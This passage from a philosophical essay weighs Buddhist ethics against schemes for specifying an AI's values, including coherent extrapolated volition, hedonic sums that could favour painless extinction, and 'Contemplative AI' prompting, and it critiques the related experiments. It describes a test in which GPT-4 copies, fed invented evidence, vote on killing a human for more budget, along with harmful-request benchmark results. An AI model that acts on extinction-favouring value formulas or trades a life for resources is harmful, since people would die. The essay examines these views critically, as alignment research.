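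But she might find it hard to keep her theory. Harris mentions a general objection to informed-desire theories. If fully informed and rational people would want something, it presumably has some feature that makes it worth wanting, and that feature may be what makes it good. The objection looks stronger if everyone would want the same thing. The desire theorist can answer that people sometimes agree because they are alike. Nearly everyone likes sweet things because human tongues are similar, and sugar needn't be good apart from our liking it. Similarly, everyone might want awakening because everyone dislikes suffering.

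The AI would not necessarily make everyone give up craving. For someone like Ruth, the end of craving is at best a medium-distance wish. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, a wish that distant has more power to prevent things than to bring them about. The AI might stop companies from building machines that feed cravings forever, but leave Ruth's ambitions alone. This protection is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky then decided that a sufficiently strong agreement should perhaps be able to rewrite the rules entirely.

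### If they disagreed

In a remark quoted on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that all of them must. Arbital gives the example that people would agree they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but would not agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. If half of humanity kept its attachments after extrapolation and half lost them, attachment would be like a choice of topping. The AI should leave it to each person, so Ruth could live for a thousand years while her neighbour became a nun.

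This outcome suits the preference theorist, but a Buddhist would say that the procedure had failed to correct a mistake that still made half of humanity suffer. CEV does little to address this complaint. According to Arbital, if no extrapolation produced agreement about anything, there would be reason to suspect that somebody had chosen a silly method. Disagreement about one subject, such as fame, isn't grounds for suspicion.

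Arbital says that vegans shouldn't need to seize control of coherent extrapolated volition to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, and even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Buddhists who wanted to prevent a future full of craving would be in a weaker position, because people's desires for success, romance and long life are often very strong, and there is no reason to think that the Buddhists' opposition would always be stronger.

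### Informed and still attached

Now suppose that Ruth has spent her fifty extra years reading the Buddhist texts and meditating, and can watch a wish arise and fade. She expects no lasting satisfaction from fame and knows that she will feel nothing when strangers read her poems, but she still wants the poems to survive.

Harris considers such a person in a note. He accepts that a Buddhist desire theorist would have to say that her life goes better if her wish comes true, provided the wish doesn't result from a cognitive error. He adds that the theorist could deny that such people exist. On this view, everyone strongly wants dissatisfaction to end, so nobody who fully understood these pursuits would remain committed to them.

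The claim that full understanding ends attachment is about human psychology, but it could easily become true by definition. If "fully understands" means "understands as an arhat does", then nobody with full understanding is attached, but only because attachment disqualifies a person from having it. The claim needs a test of understanding that doesn't mention attachment. For example, someone could ask Ruth to predict how she will feel a week, a month and a year after winning a prize. If she predicts correctly and still wants the prize, the Buddhist should either count her wish or identify the particular error behind it.

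Ruth's wish for unending life may contain an error if she wants a single lasting subject that goes on for ever, which Hidalgo would ignore. An error in her wish for readers is much harder to find. She can think of "my poems" as the ones that a certain stream of events produced and still hope that people read them.

### Why Ruth should listen to her successor

The extrapolated Ruth might no longer care whether anyone reads her poems, though the actual Ruth does. The usual reason for following the extrapolated wish is that the two are the same person, so the wish is Ruth's own better judgement. A Buddhist can't accept this reason if it means that one lasting self has both opinions. Following the wish would also let an older woman, who may never exist, give orders to a younger one, the reverse of Mira's contract, in which a young woman tried to bind an old one. Fifty years of growing up and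 a great increase in intelligence might also leave few direct psychological links between the two Ruths.

But the no-self doctrine also weakens the complaint that the extrapolated Ruth is a stranger. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines, and admits that he can't explain the appeal. Carlsmith would be inclined to choose happy puppies in the grass. Even if galaxy Joe isn't Carlsmith, Carlsmith argues, this may not matter to the view he is examining, which could require only some form of psychological continuity between them.

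If Vasubandhu is right, Ruth can't dismiss her successor merely for being a different self, because the Ruth who wakes up tomorrow won't be the same lasting self either. She can still object that too little of what she cares about has survived, or that she can't follow the steps from herself to her successor. Both objections are matters of degree. Yudkowsky's measure of distance fits this view rather well, since it depends on how hard the successor's wishes would be to explain to Ruth, not on whether the two are the same self. He could imagine handing the world to a volition that nobody now understands, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so.

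If the successor's authority doesn't come from being Ruth, it presumably comes from being better informed. But then Ruth has the same reason to listen to anyone else who is better informed. A nun with thirty years of practice may know more about craving than the AI's prediction of an older Ruth. The preference theorist can answer with Railton's internalism, the idea that what is good for Ruth must connect with something she would find attractive. A successor who developed out of Ruth's own tastes is probably a better guide to this than the nun. The successor's judgment is therefore useful evidence about what is good for Ruth, but Ruth isn't obliged to follow it.

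Yudkowsky doesn't claim that extrapolated volition answers the Buddhist critique. He thinks it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, but he says that coherent extrapolated volition has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it.

### Insight or brainwashing

Ruth also has reason to worry about how her successor came to change her mind. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that afterwards she would think it had shown her the truth. He also describes bliss machines whose users come to regard time in them as the highest good. The users may have discovered something about value, or they may be addicts. The same doubt applies to a ten-year meditation retreat from which people regularly return saying that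 fame is worthless.

One test Carlsmith considers is whether the process would have persuaded people regardless of its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, you have reason to doubt whatever he did convince you of. Ten years of seclusion and repetition might well fail this test, because they could probably instil other doctrines too. But ordinary upbringing also fails it. People become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and few of us would give up those attachments for that reason.

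A Buddhist can reply that Ruth's present outlook isn't neutral either. If she avoids the retreat, the habits that Asaṅga found underlying anger and craving still shape what she wants.

The Buddhist can also appeal to the facts. Carlsmith allows that we can use an independent standard of truth, where there is one, to tell persuasion from manipulation, and whether anything lasts is a factual question. If nothing lasts, a retreat that makes people see this has corrected them on that point. It doesn't follow that they are right to stop wanting things. A child who knows that a firework lasts four seconds can still want to watch it. To argue from impermanence that people should give up craving, the Buddhist must also claim that craving hurts and that the hurt is reason enough to give it up.

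Ruth could use her present attitudes to choose a method of idealisation, but those may contain the mistake she hopes to correct. If she asks her idealised self to choose, she first has to decide how to idealise herself. Carlsmith thinks all these options have problems, and he concludes that no hypothetical self can tell you what to value unless you choose to let it. Ruth therefore has to decide for herself how far to trust the woman who comes back from the retreat.

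### Wishes discredited by their origin

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, study arguments against values based on their origins. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values and doesn't track moral truth, so we have no justification for holding them. Dale and Saad compare this to the case of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave her the belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

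Such arguments could change what CEV recommends. If people would want an AI to use the best available evidence, and that evidence includes the origins of their values, the AI has to consider those origins. Philosophers have tried to debunk retribution and egoism in this way, and their arguments would count against Ruth's revenge and perhaps some of her ambition.

However, thirst evolved too, and that doesn't show that Ruth should go without water. A belief about baobabs is supposed to match the facts about them, but it isn't obvious what a wish for water has to match. Debunking works better against the beliefs behind a wish, such as Ruth's belief that the publisher deserves to suffer. The Buddhist argument from origins is more ambitious than the evolutionary one because its conclusion is that the beliefs behind craving are false, not just unjustified. It therefore depends more on whether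 the doctrines of no-self and momentariness are true.

Debunking can also lead an AI to reject values it should keep. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from our tribal tendencies. The AI might then reject the belief that friends and family are important, which has similar origins. An AI with a Buddhist theory of craving could likewise wrongly reject Ruth's love for her daughter, because it would find the thought "mine" in that love.

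For this reason, Dale and Saad think it better for powerful AIs to change their values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. The wrong response could make almost any safe AI dangerous, whereas a dangerous AI would remain dangerous even if it responded correctly. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different philosophical outlooks, which can act only with a high level of agreement. In a toy version, three copies of GPT-4 are shown invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies then vote on whether to kill a human in return for a slightly larger budget, and they aren't told that the human is hypothetical. If the vote must be unanimous, a single vote against prevents the killing.

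The proposal assumes that a temporary failure to act is usually less dangerous than a mistaken action, and Dale and Saad admit that this isn't true everywhere, for instance in combat or on a motorway. A Buddhist might say it isn't true in ordinary life either, since craving causes suffering every year that a bolder AI could have ended. But people who keep their attachments for another century can still give them up later, whereas if an AI removed everyone's attachments by mistake, there might be nobody left who wanted to restore them.

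## Valuing experiences instead of preferences

Extrapolated preferences still have to be somebody's, even if that somebody is a wiser Ruth who never exists. A reader who thinks the no-self doctrine rules out owners of every kind could stop counting preferences and count experiences. A simple measure would be

E(x) = Σ p_k − Σ s_k

Here k numbers the moments of experience in a future x, p_k is how pleasant moment k feels, and s_k is how much suffering it contains. Persons don't appear in the formula. Satisfying an ownerless desire need not feel like anything, and E(x) avoids this problem by adding up only what feels good or bad. The formula is modern, but one Buddhist poem argues for something close to its second half, which covers suffering.

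### Suffering that belongs to nobody

The poem is the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to becoming a bodhisattva. Its author, Śāntideva, probably lived between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) translates verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter, where Śāntideva urges the reader to protect everyone else as one protects oneself.

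Śāntideva begins by saying that other people like happiness and dislike suffering just as the reader does, and asks what makes the reader so special that he looks after only himself. An egoist could answer that other people's suffering doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the suffering of the egoist's future body doesn't hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. He adds that a hand protects a foot, although the foot's pain isn't the hand's.

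Neither comparison is very strong. Priest and colleagues point out that if a man drinks too much tonight, he will have the hangover tomorrow, so he has a causal connection with his future self that he lacks with a stranger. And a hand and a foot belong to one working body, whereas people seem to have separate interests. Śāntideva's last three verses are more ambitious:

1. A series or a collection, such as a queue or an army, is unreal.
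2. A person is only a series of events and a collection of parts, so nobody exists to own any suffering.
3. So there is no difference between "my" suffering and "yours" that could justify preventing only mine.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. So all suffering should be prevented, simply because it is suffering.

The Indian commentator Prajñākaramati explains the first step with a line of ants, which is just ants walking one behind another. The fourth step is harder to defend. Everyone agrees that their own suffering should be prevented, but an egoist doesn't agree that other people's should be. A preference theorist could also say that if suffering is bad because everyone wants to avoid it, the argument depends on what people want. Śāntideva might answer that people want to avoid suffering because it is bad, but the verse doesn't show which explanation is right.

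Śāntideva may not have written these verses. An older and much shorter version of the poem survives, and Priest and colleagues report that all the passages on ownerless suffering seem to be later additions. In the older version, the reader learns to see other beings as parts of one world, much as hands and feet are parts of one body, and to put himself in their place. The reviser thought the idea of a self was the problem. He also moved the passage into a chapter on subjects for meditation, so it may be an exercise for making people more compassionate rather than a proof that they should be. Such an exercise can work without giving anyone a reason to rank futures by E(x).

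The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab Darma Rinchen found an argument in the verses that doesn't depend on denying that persons exist. On his reading, suffering is bad in itself and nothing about me makes mine special, so I should treat all suffering as a reason to act. Priest and colleagues object that this begs the question. In Madhyamaka, suffering always belongs to someone, so the premise that suffering is bad already means that anyone's suffering is bad. They are right that the argument wouldn't convince an egoist, but many people who aren't egoists would accept the premise without proof.

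### Whether compassion needs persons

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in his book *Altruism and Reality* that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva path. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, and Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, both discuss his objection, which comes to this:

1. If persons exist even conventionally, I can tell myself apart from Archibald, and so I can still put myself first.
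2. So Śāntideva's argument works only if persons don't exist even conventionally.
3. A bodhisattva has to be able to tell someone in pain from someone who isn't, or he won't know whom to help.
4. So if the argument works, nobody can act on its conclusion.

Being able to tell people apart doesn't by itself justify treating them differently. An employer can tell left-handed workers from right-handed ones and still have no good reason to pay them differently. Harris credits Barbra Clayton with noticing that Śāntideva's reasoning resembles arguments against discrimination. On this reading, persons exist conventionally, but a merely conventional difference between them doesn't justify favouring one.

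Siderits points out that small children are unmoved when a parent tells them they'll be sorry tomorrow, and have to learn to treat tomorrow's pain as their own. He argues that if we teach them this because the convention of persons reduces suffering, the lesson should extend to other people's suffering, which they are often just as well placed to prevent. A bodhisattva's training extends it in this way. He can still distinguish persons, as he must in order to help them.

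Harris thinks Śāntideva still faces a dilemma. If my conventional identity with my future self gives me a reason to care about its welfare, it also gives me a reason to put that welfare before other people's. If it gives me no reason, because it is only a convention, I may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including mine. Śāntideva says we must prevent all suffering or none, and an opponent can choose to prevent none.

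Siderits's account rules out that choice only because he starts from the premise that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. The no-self doctrine then removes an excuse for treating one's own suffering as special, but it doesn't show that suffering is bad. The philosopher Susan Wolf made a similar objection to Parfit, arguing that his reductionism about persons has no implications for what we should value. Harris (2018) thinks this objection also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering provide an answer to it.

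In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) questions Williams's assumption that a conventional person must be a separate individual. Harris describes the alternative as a bodhisattva regarding other people's selves as part of his own. This view fits the older verses about the world as one body better than the later ones about suffering that belongs to nobody.

Williams also denied that a pain could exist without a subject, because how a pain feels is always how it feels to someone. Siderits accepts that Śāntideva's argument requires pains that ultimately have no subject, though in everyday terms somebody feels every pain. But he argues that if pain has to be somebody's because it is a state that makes an organism act to stop it, then pain depends on a nervous system and is as much a construction as the person. This is a problem for Williams, who thought that pain has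 a nature of its own, but it would also be a problem for anyone who hoped that experiences were more real than the people who have them.

### From momentary events to hedonism

Hidalgo argues that pleasure is the only thing an Abhidharma philosopher can consistently call good in itself. He doesn't claim that ancient Buddhists were hedonists, only that their account of reality implies hedonism:

1. Only dharmas, the simple momentary events of the Abhidharma, ultimately exist.
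2. Something can be intrinsically good only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be intrinsically good.
4. Pleasant feeling tone is the only dharma that could plausibly be intrinsically good.
5. So only pleasure is intrinsically good.

If the argument works, desire theory is false, because a desire relates a subject to a possible state of affairs and so has parts. The argument would also rule out friendship as a good, because friendship requires friends and so has parts too.

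The second premise needs the most support. Hidalgo defines a conventionally true statement as one that reliably leads to successful practice, and counts a practice as successful only if it promotes well-being. For example, "The engine light on my car is on" is conventionally true because saying it gets the car fixed, which makes the driver better off. People therefore have to know what well-being is before they can tell what is conventionally true, so it would be circular to say that friendship is part of well-being as a matter of conventional truth.

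The circularity disappears if a "successful" conversation is one that achieves its purpose. The driver wanted the mechanic to find the fault, and he did, so their conversation succeeded whether or not a working car improves her life. The circularity also disappears if the word "friend" refers to whatever normally causes people to use it, as on Das's reading of Vasubandhu. The second premise therefore holds only for someone who accepts Hidalgo's version of conventional truth.

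Even if the premise is true, it may also undermine hedonism as a theory of well-being. Hidalgo says that a person's life goes as well as the sum of the pleasures in it. But a life is a collection of events, so on this premise it is no more real than an army. G. E. Moore claims that a whole can be worth more than its parts, as when someone takes pleasure in a beautiful object. Hidalgo replies that wholes can't have extra value if they don't exist. By the same reasoning, a life can't have its own total of pleasure, so the argument supports at most the impersonal claim that pleasure is good wherever it occurs. That claim is all E(x) requires, but it isn't a theory of what is good for Ana.

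To support the fourth premise, Hidalgo considers the other mental dharmas, such as perception and volition, and finds none that seems valuable in itself. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. To show that pleasure is valuable, he imagines that an evildoer implants a device in your brain that blocks all pleasure but still lets you look after your children and pursue your projects. Almost everyone would agree that the device is terrible for you. But suppose a second device blocked only your compassion and left all your pleasures intact. Many people would think that you had lost something then too, even if you never noticed and nobody suffered as a result.

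Buddhist texts call compassion a wholesome dharma. Hidalgo replies that "wholesome" may mean only useful, since the texts also apply it to the fear of wrongdoing, which is hard to value for its own sake. This is a fair caution about the word, but it doesn't show that compassion is merely useful. He also excludes virtue because it is a complex disposition or state. But according to DesPardes' *Buddhist Ethics and the Bodhisattva Path*, a review of Harris's book on Śāntideva, Buddhist names for virtues refer mainly to present mental states, not habits. Compassion, for example, is the present wish to remove suffering. If this is right, Hidalgo's reason for excluding virtue doesn't apply.

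It is also unclear what all pleasures have in common. Parfit thought that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive feeling. Many philosophers conclude that a pleasure is any experience the person likes, but Hidalgo can't agree, because an experience together with somebody's liking for it has parts. He says there are many pleasant feeling tones, which people group under one word because it is useful. Later Buddhist philosophers thought people did this with all general terms. But Hidalgo has argued that well-being can't depend on what is merely conventional, and "pleasure" in his theory now refers to a conventional group. He could answer that each feeling is good in itself, whatever we call it. We would then need to recognise good feelings one at a time, and calling them all "pleasures" would add nothing.

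Hidalgo replied to Nozick's experience machine that some of our wishes go unsatisfied outside it too, but this reply covered only wishes about the self. Nozick also thought we would refuse to plug in because we want contact with a deeper reality. Hidalgo answers that ordinary perception is an illusion too, since we seem to see lasting furniture and people where there are only momentary events. Anyone who wants to discover the truth can reason and introspect inside the machine as well as outside it.

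However, the illusion inside the machine is worse than the illusion of a lasting self. A woman who comforts her daughter may be wrong to think that either of them is a lasting thing, but she still stops some suffering. Inside the machine, the daughter she comforts isn't there. A hedonist can object to this only if the real daughter is worse off, and she wouldn't be if she were enjoying herself in a machine of her own. If machines could look after everyone safely and give them the most pleasure, Hidalgo's theory would favour a world in which everyone plugged in.

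That world ranks lower on Charles Goodman's reading of Buddhist ethics in *Consequences of Compassion*. Goodman thinks Buddhist ethics is a form of consequentialism, the view that what we should do depends on how good the results are for everyone. He counts virtue as well as happiness among the good results, so a future full of pleasure may still lack something if nobody in it is wise or kind. But the textual evidence for treating virtue as a separate good is uncertain. Hidalgo, citing Goodman, says that ancient Indian thinkers didn't clearly distinguish what is good in itself from what is useful.

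### Replacing people and ending life

Suppose Ana has forty years left, each worth 5 after subtracting its suffering. Her remaining life adds 40 × 5 = 200 to E(x). If someone killed her painlessly in her sleep and caused another person to be born who would live forty years worth 6 each, that person's life would add 40 × 6 = 240 instead. E(x) would be higher in the second future, as long as the killing lowered everyone else's total by less than 40. Adding virtue to the score doesn't protect Ana, because her replacement could be kinder as well as happier.

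A defender of E(x) can say that a practice of killing people to make room for happier ones would terrify everybody. Siderits's account supports this, since he thinks the convention of persons helps people review their conduct and plan ahead. This is a good reason not to adopt the practice in ordinary life, but it is no reason against replacing everyone at once, since nobody would be left to be afraid. It also doesn't explain why killing Ana would wrong her in particular.

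If pleasure doesn't count, the formula becomes

E(x) = −Σ s_k

This score can never be higher than 0, and an empty world scores exactly 0. A world of arhats scores slightly less, since arhats still feel physical pain. A painless end to all life therefore scores higher than universal awakening. If the formula counted only the suffering that craving causes, the two futures would score the same, which is not much better. Śāntideva isn't committed to this, because his verses mention happiness too. But his final argument is only about suffering, and someone who adopted it as a complete theory of value would reach this result.

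Counting happiness makes extinction less attractive if most lives contain more pleasure than pain. A Buddhist may doubt that most lives do, because of the subtler kinds of suffering that Harris describes. If that suffering outweighs our pleasures, painless extinction would rank above the world continuing as it is, but still below a world of happy arhats.

### What Buddhists can say in reply

For someone who believes in rebirth, the main answer is that death doesn't end suffering. If Ana dies while she still has cravings, she will be reborn. If all life on Earth ended, its inhabitants would be reborn in other worlds, since Buddhists recognise many. Replacing Ana with a baby would also achieve much less than it seems to, because the baby would continue an earlier stream rather than add a new one. These replies are inferences from the doctrine of rebirth. They work well if it is true, but a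 reader who rejects it can't use them.

The philosopher Evan Thompson thinks that Śāntideva's arguments "fall apart" without rebirth, according to the Indian Philosophy Blog's *Śāntideva’s passages on enemies and their context* (2020). In one of his examples, Śāntideva reasons that he deserves an attacker's blow because he has hurt others in the past. However, the argument about ownerless suffering doesn't depend on past or future lives, so a reader who rejects rebirth can still accept it. That reader is in the most difficult position, because she accepts an argument that points towards extinction without the belief in rebirth that would have blocked that conclusion.

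Buddhists also have a precept against killing. The monastic code expels a monk who deliberately kills a human being or who praises death to someone who then dies because of it. In one recorded case, monks praise death to a sick monk out of compassion, he dies, and the Buddha rules that they have broken the rule. This case is close to the objection because the monks wanted to relieve suffering. But some Buddhist texts allow exceptions to the precept. In a well-known Mahāyāna story, the Buddha in an earlier life is a ship's captain who kills a robber, partly to save him from going to hell for murdering five hundred passengers.

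A reader who rejects rebirth can keep the precept against killing, but she needs a reason for it that E(x) doesn't supply. If her reason is that killing usually causes suffering, the precept won't apply to a painless extinction. Theravāda commentators held that an intention to kill always contains aversion, even if the killer believes he is being merciful. That would be an objection to the killer's state of mind that doesn't depend on any later life. But it doesn't apply to a world in which everyone painlessly and willingly stops having children, since nobody in it kills anyone.

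Buddhists also deny that nirvana is annihilation, so they can say that the Buddha didn't recommend an empty world. In the Pali canon, a monk named Yamaka claims that an arhat is destroyed at death. Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, questions him about arhats much as King Milinda questioned Nāgasena about himself. Yamaka can't find a real arhat even among the living, so he withdraws the claim that one is destroyed. Withdrawing it keeps him from misdescribing nirvana, but it gives no reason to oppose extinction. If there is nobody for death to destroy, a painless end to life destroys nobody either. For a reader who thinks that death ends the stream of experience, no experience follows either the last arhat's death or the last ordinary person's.

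The Buddha's warning against craving for non-existence depends less on rebirth. Someone who longs for everything to end may be driven by disgust, which would make his judgement of other people's lives unreliable. But a person could favour extinction calmly, out of pity, and the warning wouldn't apply to her. Without rebirth, the most direct way to avoid the conclusion is to count happiness or virtue as well as suffering, and to show that the lives people could lead contain enough of it. Neither this nor the precept, if kept only for its results, explains why Ana shouldn't be replaced.

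### If nothing ultimately exists

Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which denies that pains are ultimately real. Priest and colleagues therefore doubt that he could have used the claim that only suffering ultimately exists to argue that suffering matters and persons don't. They say that if we could disregard whatever exists only conventionally, we could disregard suffering too.

The same reasoning undermines Hidalgo's argument. If something must ultimately exist to be good, and nothing ultimately exists, then nothing is good, including pleasure. A Madhyamaka philosopher who isn't a nihilist about value therefore has to reject his second premise. Without that premise, friendship and the satisfaction of a desire can be good even though they have parts. She may still think that only experiences matter, but she has to defend that view by comparing it with its rivals in everyday terms,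 as other hedonists do.

Siderits suggests, only as a possibility, that Śāntideva was teaching in stages. The eighth chapter provisionally treats suffering as more real than persons, and the ninth then argues that everything is equally empty. Williams had worried that people would find a bodhisattva cold if he helped them only because there was suffering in their vicinity. Siderits thinks this worry fades at the second stage, because nothing is then more real than persons and the bodhisattva can pay attention to each of them as an individual. If Siderits is right, a bodhisattva could object to replacing Ana because she is Ana. The bodhisattva would still have to explain why that matters, because Ana could be as real as her pain without being as important.

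## Valuing virtue, care and practice instead of preferences

A bodhisattva may not need a formula to explain why he refuses to kill Ana and replace her with someone happier. We can ask what a compassionate person would do on learning that her death would raise the world's score, and presumably he wouldn't kill her. Some modern scholars think Buddhist ethics as a whole works roughly like this. If they are right, a Buddhist who stops judging futures by preferences doesn't need another quantity to maximise, because Buddhism offers a way of living and of seeing other people. This is an inference, since none of these scholars was writing about how to rank futures.

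### Nirvana as a virtuous life

Damien Keown argued in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) that nirvana consists partly of virtues. He rejected the view that morality is only a means of reaching nirvana, which people can leave behind once they get there. That view draws on a parable in which the Buddha compares his teaching to a raft, which a man would be foolish to keep carrying after he has crossed the river. But the texts describe arhats, people who have reached nirvana, as kind and truthful, and one discourse in the Pali canon compares moral conduct and wisdom to two hands that wash each other. Keown concluded that an arhat keeps both.

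He compares nirvana to eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. Aristotle thought that exercising courage and generosity was a large part of living well, not just a way to achieve it. Similarly, someone who gives freely, wishes others well and understands craving already has part of what makes nirvana good.

In Charles Goodman's consequentialism, virtue is also valuable, but as one of the results that people should produce. Śāntideva tells the reader to welcome an enemy like a treasure found at home, because nobody can practise patience without someone to be patient with. If patience were a result to maximise, a planner would have some reason to create enemies for people. A follower of Keown can reply that a planner who did so would lack compassion.

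Virtue can't be the only good, though. Compassion would have little point if suffering weren't bad. A world where kind people always fail to help is surely worse than one where equally kind people sometimes succeed.

The preference theorist's objection to giving Ben monastic calm also applies to giving him compassion, if he doesn't want it. To answer it, Keown has to claim that compassion is good for Ben whether or not he ever wants it, as an objective list theorist would. It isn't enough to say that Ben would value compassion once he had it, because the users of Carlsmith's bliss machines also come to value what the machines give them.

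### Seeing other people differently

In *Buddhist Ethics* (2021), the philosopher Jay Garfield calls Buddhist ethics a moral phenomenology, meaning that it mainly concerns how the world appears to a person. Most of us experience ourselves as the centre of a world in which other people are friends, strangers or obstacles, depending on how they affect us. Buddhists train themselves in friendliness, care, joy at other people's success, and impartiality. This training changes how they see others, and so how they act. Garfield prefers to translate *karuṇā* as "care" rather than "compassion", because "care" implies a readiness to act and not just a feeling.

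In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) make a point about AI with an example that also suits Garfield's reading. A climber is so intent on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber and tells himself that he had to. On Garfield's view, the first climber went wrong before he started to reason, when he saw the injured climber as an obstacle.

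Keown and Garfield would therefore judge a future by different standards from a preference theorist's. Suppose two cities treat all their sick equally well. In one, the residents notice when a neighbour is ill and look after him. In the other, machines do all the nursing and the residents never think about illness. If everyone in both cities gets what they want, W(x), the sum of satisfied preferences, is the same for both. Keown would prefer the first city because its people are more generous, and Garfield would prefer it because of how they see one another. But if the machines saved more lives, we couldn't use either view to decide how many extra deaths to accept for the sake of having the kinder city.

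### Contemplative AI

Laukkonen and colleagues want to give AI systems something like this way of seeing, an approach they call Contemplative AI. They expect rules imposed from outside to fail once a system is much cleverer than the people who wrote them. They hope a system with the right understanding of the world would behave well without such rules, and they base that understanding on four principles.

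Mindfulness means the system keeps watching its own reasoning, so it notices if a new subgoal is taking over. Emptiness means it treats its goals, beliefs and values as provisional. A system that understands non-duality doesn't regard the boundary between itself and others as fundamental, so it doesn't put itself first. Boundless care is impartial concern for the suffering of all beings. Laukkonen and colleagues think wisdom is cold without compassion and compassion is "dumb" without wisdom, so they want the four together.

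They suggest three ways to build the principles into AI systems. Engineers could design a new kind of system around them, write them into a charter that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, or reward a model during training whenever its written reasoning shows one of the four qualities.

### Holding values lightly

Laukkonen and colleagues infer from emptiness that there are no universal values, true in every context, that anyone could or should build into a machine. They express the idea in a formula:

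F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o|s) p(s)^α ) ] ds

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is the probability the system assigned to s before observing o, and p(o|s) is the probability of observing o if s is true. The system adopts the beliefs q(s) that minimize F, which are proportional to p(o|s) p(s)^α, where α sets how much weight the earlier beliefs p(s) get.

For example, suppose a system puts the probability that Ana wants to be left alone at 90 per cent, and she then does something that is three times as likely if she wants help. With α = 1, the probability falls to 75 per cent. With α = 0.5 it falls to 50 per cent, and with α = 0 it falls to 25 per cent. A lower α makes the system quicker to revise a mistaken estimate.

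It also makes the system quicker to give up a sound conviction, and so may make it easier to corrupt. If the system treats a clever argument for torture as evidence, the same calculation that corrects a mistaken conviction would weaken its conviction that torture is wrong.

Nāgārjuna's doctrine of emptiness doesn't obviously support the conclusion that values are provisional. An empty rule, one with no nature of its own, can still hold in every context. The rules of chess, for instance, are entirely conventional, yet in every game they forbid a player to move into check. Emptiness also applies equally to everything, so it gives no special reason to treat values as provisional.

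Boundless care makes the problem worse. In the sample charter that Laukkonen and colleagues provide, one clause makes relieving suffering "the foundational criterion" for interpreting all the others, but under another, the system should not treat any single objective as final. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty, since they say that the clauses about emptiness must be open to question. It might be better for the system to hold firmly to caring while staying flexible about what care requires on each occasion. That seems sensible, but it means building in at least one fixed value.

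### Tests on language models

Laukkonen and colleagues tested the principles by adding them to prompts for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark designed to draw harmful answers from models on subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request in seven conditions, one with the request alone and six with added instructions based on one or more of the principles. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 0 to 100.

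| Added instructions | Mean score | Gain | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | 5.23 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | 9.44 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | 9.96 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | 11.84 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | 12.21 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.71 | 15.29 | 0.96 |

The effect size d is the gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. Laukkonen and colleagues report only the 0.96; the other effect sizes can be calculated from their means and standard deviations. The gain from emptiness was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Their analysis treated the seven sets of answers as independent, although all came from the same 100 requests. Comparing the answers request by request would probably have been better at detecting small effects, so the effect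 of emptiness may be real but small.

"Prior relaxation" was a more structured version of emptiness, in which the model wrote down its own biases before answering. It did better than emptiness alone, but its instructions also included questions about possible harms and ethical considerations, so the improvement may have come from thinking about harm rather than from holding beliefs lightly.

The scoring is a larger problem. The judge gave 40 per cent of the marks for depth of wisdom, an empathetic tone and constructive guidance, which are close to what the model had been instructed to show. A 38-point rise in the scores for these three qualities would alone account for the whole gain of 15.29. The same model also wrote the answers it judged. The experiment had no condition with secular instructions of similar length, such as "think carefully about who might get hurt", so it can't show that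 the Buddhist content made the difference.

Laukkonen and colleagues also print some of the answers. When a user asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, the unaided model explained how, while the model with all four principles recommended respectful dialogue. But when a man asked for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving, the unaided model refused and told him to respect her decision, much as a compassionate friend might have done.

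In an informal blog post, *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo tested the four principles in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Three small language models each played 20 rounds against six fixed strategies, with and without the principles. With the principles, cooperation rose from 52.5 to 99.2 per cent in Qwen 2.5, from 61.7 to 70 per cent in Qwen 3.5 and from 75 to 87.5 per cent in GPT-4o-mini.

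With the principles, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of the 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected, and lost 96 points to 1. This is a good example of the "dumb" compassion that Laukkonen and colleagues warn about, and it shows that a high rate of cooperation doesn't imply good judgement. Shimo suggests that more intelligent models resist such instructions, but one run on each of three models is far too little evidence for this.

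### Care as the driver of intelligence

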